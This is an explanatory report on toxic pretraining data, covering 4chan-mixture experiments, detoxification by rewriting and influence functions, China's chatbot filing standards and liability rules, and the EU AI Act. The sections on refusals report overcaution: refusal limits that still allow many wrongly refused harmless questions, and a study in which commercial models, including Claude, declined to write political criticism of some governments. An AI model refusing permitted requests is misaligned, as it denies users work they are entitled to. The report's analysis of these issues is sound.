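Researchers trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on mixtures of C4 and posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The posts made up 0% to 25% of each mixture and came from the same public collection that Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan. Every mixture contained the same amount of clean text from C4. The researchers ran the training twice for each mixture.

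The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Ordinary fine-tuning uses example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and makes the better one more probable. Steering changes the model's internal state while it writes. Perspective scored the results on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Later treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
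|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Before any treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly worse than the one trained only on C4, as earlier research would predict, but it did better after every treatment. Preference training barely helped the C4-only model but cut the other model's ToxiGen score from 49.5 to 27.5. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model trained with 4chan data was only slightly better.

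Adding more 4chan data helped only up to a point. After preference training, the ToxiGen score worsened from 26.9 with 15% 4chan data to 29.3 with 20%. With steering, the best mixture contained 10%.

### Why abusive text might make a model easier to correct

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. But a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. If the direction for toxicity is close to the direction for a harmless concept, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs the harmless concept.

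They measure this overlap as entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. With N concepts in M dimensions, the highest entanglement cannot be lower than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

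The researchers trained a tiny model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, for which this limit is 0.43. Each concept was an artificial sequence of symbols. Sequences that were rare in the training data had more entangled directions than the rest. As the researchers added examples, the entanglement fell towards about 0.8, the average for the others.

C4 contains little abuse, so by analogy a model trained on it should separate toxicity poorly from other concepts. To test this on Olmo, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of each of the model's 384 attention heads, which are small components of the network. The classifiers were more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan data, but only by about one percentage point on average. The improvement was greater among the heads with the most accurate classifiers, which matters because steering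 acts only on the top 30.

This is reasonable evidence that 4chan text sharpened the model's representation of toxicity. It doesn't prove that the sharper representation caused the better results, particularly for preference training, which doesn't use the classifiers.

### How much the experiment proves

Li and colleagues call their work a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data. That claim is too strong for a study that trained a one-billion-parameter model twice on each data mixture. Their steering results also depend on how much fluency a developer will give up. Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity scores, but it made the writing much worse, raising the perplexity of the model trained with 10% 4chan data from about 14 to 25.

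A fairer comparison matches the two models for fluency. The model with 4chan had a perplexity of about 17 under medium steering, and the C4 model had one of about 18 under strong steering. At those settings, the model with 4chan scored much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Preference training is better evidence for the theory, because it gave the model with 4chan a large advantage on both tests with almost no difference in fluency.

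Adding 4chan text might also help less when a company's post-training is more thorough. Preference training lowered the C4 model's ToxiGen score by only 2.5 points, whereas Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1 8B removed most of the toxic output on harmless prompts, although the tests differ.

It is also unclear which property of 4chan helped. Besides being abusive, its posts are short and conversational, unlike most pages in C4. They are also more mixed than Li and colleagues assume in treating the board as almost completely toxic. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) reports an average Perspective score of only 0.19 for 100,000 pairs of messages from the same board. Perspective misses some coded abuse, but part of the benefit could have come from ordinary conversation.

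### Rewriting offensive text

Jiang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a compromise between deleting such text and leaving it unchanged. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite the 4chan messages to remove the abuse but keep any useful information. The average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that Gemini had invented.

To test whether rewriting preserved the information, Jiang and colleagues also had Gemini turn facts from the original messages into quiz questions. A small model trained on the rewritten messages answered 92% of 5,000 questions correctly, more than before the training. Because Gemini selected the facts, the quiz may omit information that it missed.

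Rewriting text takes up to about a third as much computing as training a model on the same text, although a developer can reuse the result and a smaller model can do some of the work. Rewriting every page of a large corpus would be wasteful, because a classifier that needs little computing can first pick out the pages that need it.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, developed a more elaborate method for rewriting hate speech. A small model trained on hate speech indicates which words to avoid, while a larger model writes several versions. A program then selects a version that is low in toxicity and close to the original in meaning. After training on the rewritten text, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability on the main ToxiGen categories fell from 0.54 to 0.18, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 0.59 to 0.16.

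Fluency fell considerably. Llama 2's perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and its output became more repetitive. All four models had already been pretrained on ordinary text, so the results support using rewritten text for later training but don't show what would happen if it replaced the original text in pretraining. A polite rewrite can also preserve a prejudiced claim, which might be worse in a corpus than an obvious insult because a toxicity classifier would be less likely to detect it.

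### When to introduce the difficult material

If a model needs to learn about offensive text, its developer must decide when to introduce it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They used only safe text until they added harmful material, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training. They had rewritten this material with an explanation of the danger or turned it into examples of refusals. They trained another model on safe text throughout.

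With ordinary word-by-word sampling, the raw models that received this material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. When the researchers also put a marker in the harmful passages and used a search that rejected continuations likely to lead to it, starting early worked best. The timing had little effect on general ability, and average test scores ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%.

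This supports Li and colleagues' view that removing all harmful text can backfire. But Sam and colleagues measured how often a model complied with harmful requests, not how often it produced insults. Models that started on the special material earlier also received more of it, which makes the effect of timing harder to isolate. The amount alone cannot explain the pattern, though, because the safest starting point was usually in the middle.

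### Training against the offensive words

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, keep offensive text in the corpus but reverse the usual pretraining penalty, −log p, for the tokens most responsible for toxic output:

−(sum of log p for all other tokens) + (sum of log p for the marked tokens)

Training makes this total as small as possible, so the model learns to make ordinary tokens more probable and marked tokens less probable.

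The researchers choose the tokens using influence functions, which estimate how learning from a piece of text changes a model's later output. They score each token in the corpus by how much it would raise the probability of known toxic continuations, minus how much it would raise the probability of harmless ones. The program marks tokens with very high scores and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus.

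The results for Pythia-1B, a small model that they trained on OpenWebText, show how this compares with ordinary filters:

| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic openings | Toxicity probability, toxic openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.85 | 18.7 |
| Word list | 0.26 | 0.64 | 18.5 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.20 | 0.51 | 18.6 |
| Preference training | 0.17 | 0.69 | 19.1 |
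| IF-Guide | 0.03 | 0.10 | 22.2 |

IF-Guide had an advantage in this test because the researchers used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose its toxic examples and to score the output. The gap was smaller when they scored the output with a classifier designed for implicit toxicity. IF-Guide's toxicity probability over all openings was 0.23, compared with 0.41 for the toxicity filter and 0.56 for the untreated model.

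Simply deleting influential text worked badly. In an early trial with a cruder version of the score, removing half the corpus lowered toxicity by only a third and raised perplexity by 21%. Like Li and colleagues' experiment, this result suggests that a model can learn to avoid abuse better when its training data includes some.

The calculation is practical for a dataset the size of C4. With a small model doing the scoring, one Nvidia H100 chip takes 7.5 hours per billion tokens, or about 1,170 hours for C4's 156 billion. A developer can also apply the method to a finished model. Coalson and colleagues did this with Pythia-2.8B, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, and found that about 400 million extra tokens, or 0.13% of the original training, were enough for a large reduction. Across the models they treated this way, perplexity rose by no more than 0.5%.

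### Raw releases, finished products and current practice

For a raw release such as GPT-J, the most relevant results are those in the first row of Li and colleagues' table and those of Longpre and colleagues. Both show that more offensive text in the corpus leads to more offensive output, which reaches the user of a raw model uncorrected. The developer should therefore filter with a classifier at a moderate threshold, or briefly train the model further, as Coalson and colleagues did. Review is still necessary in either case, since even Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter only reduced the score on non-toxic openings from 41.8 to 19.8.

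A company that sells a post-trained chatbot has less reason to filter its training data strictly, because its users never interact with the raw model and its output filter may need knowledge of abuse that strict filtering removes. The evidence favours keeping a modest amount of offensive text, preferably labelled or rewritten, over deleting everything a classifier flags. It does not yet justify adding 4chan text to the training data of a large commercial model, because nobody has shown that the benefit holds at that scale or after more thorough post-training.

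Open-weight chat models fall between these cases, because users can undo much of the post-training. If the training corpus was full of abuse, the model that remains may be more offensive than one trained on filtered text. Li and colleagues' raw scores suggest this, so a developer who publishes a model's weights has a stronger reason to filter than one who keeps them on its own servers.

Most developers filter lightly and rely on post-training for the rest. In February 2026, Sam and colleagues described the usual corpus filters as simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from certain addresses or with explicit profanity. Some developers also select educational pages, which tend to be less toxic but still include harmful examples. Stranisci and Hardmeier had already noticed the shift towards post-training in the reports they read.

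Developers who filter their training data with Perspective will have to replace it when the service closes, and then check again whose text the new filter deletes.

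## China's rules: filtering and human checks required by law

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China has much less choice about removing offensive text from its training data than Google and EleutherAI, which were free to decide for themselves. The authorities expect the company to filter the data, have people check samples, test the model and file the service with the internet regulator.

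### One regulation and two technical documents

The Chinese central government's binding rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public. A university or company that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt. The Measures ban content including obscenity and incitement to subversion, and they require steps to prevent discrimination. A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and complete a filing procedure.

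The numerical limits come from TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, not from the Measures. SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, explains what a company should test before filing. A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which appears in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

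The two documents contain nearly the same numbers but give them different weight:

| Requirement | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| No training source with more than 5% unlawful or harmful content | Required | Required |
| Filtered data at least 96% acceptable to people and 98% to a program | Required | Reference appendix |
| At least 90% of test answers acceptable | Required | Required |
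| At least 95% of forbidden questions refused, and at most 5% of permitted ones | Required | Reference appendix |
| List of at least 10,000 keywords | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Staff to monitor the service | Required | Required |

A catalogue entry for *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) lists it as a recommended standard, so even its "required" items are not law in themselves. But its stated purpose is to support filing and testing, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble filing its service. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard.

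By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services under the Measures, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration because they rely on a model that someone else has already filed.

### A homework helper from corpus to launch

Suppose a company is building a homework helper for Chinese schoolchildren. It first samples every website, dataset or commercial collection it might use for training, either manually, by keyword or with a classifier. If 62 of 1,000 pages sampled from a forum are unlawful or harmful, the company has to leave out the whole forum, but it may use a site where only 30 in 1,000 are. After collecting the text, it samples each source again.

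A program then filters everything that remains. To check the result, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and no more than 4% may fail. A program also checks at least a tenth of the data, and no more than 2% of that may fail. For 50 million documents, a tenth is 5 million, of which up to 100,000 may fail. The program's limit is probably lower because it misses some of what a person would notice.

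These limits are fairly loose for ordinary insults. Gehman and colleagues counted 2.1% of OpenWebText's documents as toxic, so it would have narrowly failed the program's check. The comparison is rough because the Chinese documents cover 29 kinds of unlawful or harmful content, including copyright infringement and breaches of privacy.

People also label examples for post-training. The company must train and test these workers, and a second person has to approve every safety-related label.

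The finished model then answers at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which covers 31 kinds of risk. People judge the answers, and a program carries out a similar test. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in each test. The answers are tested before any further processing, so the company can't pass by relying on an output filter.

Two smaller question banks test refusals, one containing forbidden questions and the other permitted ones. If the company draws 300 questions from each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones.

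Under the 2024 document, a company that does its own safety assessment must have the report signed by its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the legal part of the assessment. The company submits the report when it files the service.

After launch, a program checks what children type. Under the 2024 document, providers should take measures such as suspending users who enter prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, providers can choose their own limits if they announce them. They must have enough staff for the size of the service to follow policy changes and analyse complaints. If a provider discovers illegal output, the Measures require it to stop the output, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

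Nobody has to approve individual answers, which keeps the human work manageable. At 20 seconds per item, one person could read the 4,000 training items, the 1,000 test answers and the answers to 600 refusal questions in about 31 hours. Labelling, monitoring and sampling the sources would take more time, but the reading before launch doesn't grow with the number of users.

The main weakness is that the 90% threshold applies to all the risks together. Violence, obscenity and pornography form a single risk, with a suggested minimum of 50 questions. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on this risk, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points, so passing the test would not show that the homework helper avoids lewd text.

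For models that run on a phone or other device, the standard also requires the provider to include an output filter module. The module must check the model's output with keywords or similar technology, keep a log, and update its keywords when the device is online.

### Insults, obscenity and politics in one list

The first group of risks in the standard is content that violates "socialist core values", which includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. A second group covers nine kinds of discrimination, and a later group includes defamation. The standard does not list ordinary swearing, so a crude sentence that insults nobody might be acceptable.

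Companies use the same keywords, classifiers, test questions and staff for all of these. The suggested list of 10,000 keywords should contain at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, and the company decides how to use the rest. The documents suggest updating the list every week, which lets the company add a new slur, or just as easily the name of a protest or a new nickname for a politician.

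There is a good case for the rules against ethnic hatred and discrimination, which protect readers from abuse and resemble rules in many other countries. The ban on harming the national image instead protects the state from criticism. Because the same filter enforces both, a company can't easily protect readers without also building the means of censorship, and a user who gets a refusal may not be able to tell which rule caused it.

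### Wrongly refused questions

The 5% limit on refusing permitted questions is unusual because few rules on offensive output restrict false positives. The permitted questions must cover subjects that a cautious company would be tempted to block, such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and national heroes, as well as gender and health.

A 5% limit on wrong refusals can still allow many of them. If users ask 100,000 questions, of which 1,000 deserve a refusal, a model that barely met both limits would correctly refuse 950 and wrongly refuse 4,950, or about five for each correct refusal. Most everyday questions are less sensitive than those in the test, so the real number of wrong refusals should be much lower.

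The limit on wrong refusals does little to protect political speech. The company writes both question banks, so it can put a politically awkward question among those the model must refuse. Evasive or one-sided answers also don't count as refusals. Neither document requires companies to publish their refusal rates, so outsiders cannot check how often models wrongly refuse ordinary users' questions.

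A July 2026 study offers indirect evidence about political refusals. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta set up, gave ten commercial models seven kinds of request for political criticism, such as a pamphlet or limerick. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the models, answering a user in Australia, were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Japan, Taiwan and Britain than in China, Thailand or Saudi Arabia. Anthropic's Claude wrote a pamphlet against King Charles III but declined to write one against China's leader.

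The board could not determine the cause. It suggested that the models had absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies had weighed legal risks. The study doesn't show that China's filing rules changed foreign models, and it didn't measure how often Chinese services refuse harmless questions. A study in *Nature* in May gives some support to the training-data explanation. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is generally not considered one, but in Chinese it answered that this depends on the definition. If a government shapes what people publish in a language, foreign models trained on that text can reflect its influence even without a filter.

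### Who is liable in China

The Measures hold a provider responsible as the producer of the content its service generates. Regulators can warn the provider, order corrections and suspend the service. Courts decide whether the provider must also compensate someone the chatbot has defamed.

In September 2026, China's highest court issued 24 articles of guidance on disputes over AI. The court based them on existing laws because China has no dedicated AI law yet, as it explains in *Supreme People's Court Issues Opinion on Disputes Involving AI* (2026). Under the guidance, a defendant is liable only if at fault, unless another law provides otherwise. A provider becomes liable for chatbot output that damages a person's reputation or privacy if that person notifies it and it fails to act in time. Users who deliberately induce such output are liable themselves.

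A court official quoted by Zhong (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When AI-Generated Content Infringes Rights?*, said that providers could not be required to predict, review and block every infringing output in advance. There is too much of it, and providers do not know what users will type. This is consistent with the filing rules, which require good results on samples, not a perfect filter. But notification protects people only after the harm, and it works best when the output targets an identifiable person, since a slur against a whole group may leave nobody able to bring a claim.

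Before the guidance, Chinese courts had decided at least two well-known cases about chatbots' false statements. They held the provider liable in a case about invented criminal accusations, but not in China's first "AI hallucination" case, according to People's Court Daily's *Technology Is Not an Exemption Card* (2026).

In the part of the guidance on intellectual property, the court says that someone who offers free open-source code and discloses its functions and safety risks may escape liability, as People's Court Daily reports in *People First, AI for Good* (2026). It is unclear whether this covers a model's parameters. If it does, a warning like the one on GPT-J's model card would help protect the developer from liability. A company that used such a model in a public chatbot would still have to meet the filing rules itself.

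### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies much more on disclosure. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have had to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, they list the main datasets and most heavily used websites, and describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content, for instance with keywords or classifiers. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*.

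The Act sets no maximum share of illegal text and no pass rate for answers about insults or obscenity. A provider that did little filtering could meet this duty by accurately describing what it did. Most rude or lewd text is legal in Europe, so the question about illegal content does not cover it. Researchers and customers can compare providers' summaries, but they can't learn from a summary how often a model produces abuse.

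Open-weight models are only partly exempt. If the licence is free and open and the parameters are public, the provider need not prepare the technical documents that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. The provider must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not apply if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

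Small raw models may fall outside these duties altogether. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model. A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For GPT-J this gives

6 × 6 billion × 402 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²²

or about a seventh of the minimum. A similar model released today would probably not need a training summary, even though its output could be just as offensive as GPT-J's.

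The Act also leaves open who must compensate someone a chatbot insults. That depends mainly on each country's laws on defamation, insult and hate speech. Under those laws, whoever publishes the text is often the easiest to sue. In 2022 the Commission proposed common rules to make claims over AI easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A new directive on defective products covers software placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It provides compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, but not for offence alone. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A volunteer group that gave away a raw model would therefore face little risk under the directive, while a company that built the model into a paid product could be liable if the output made someone ill.
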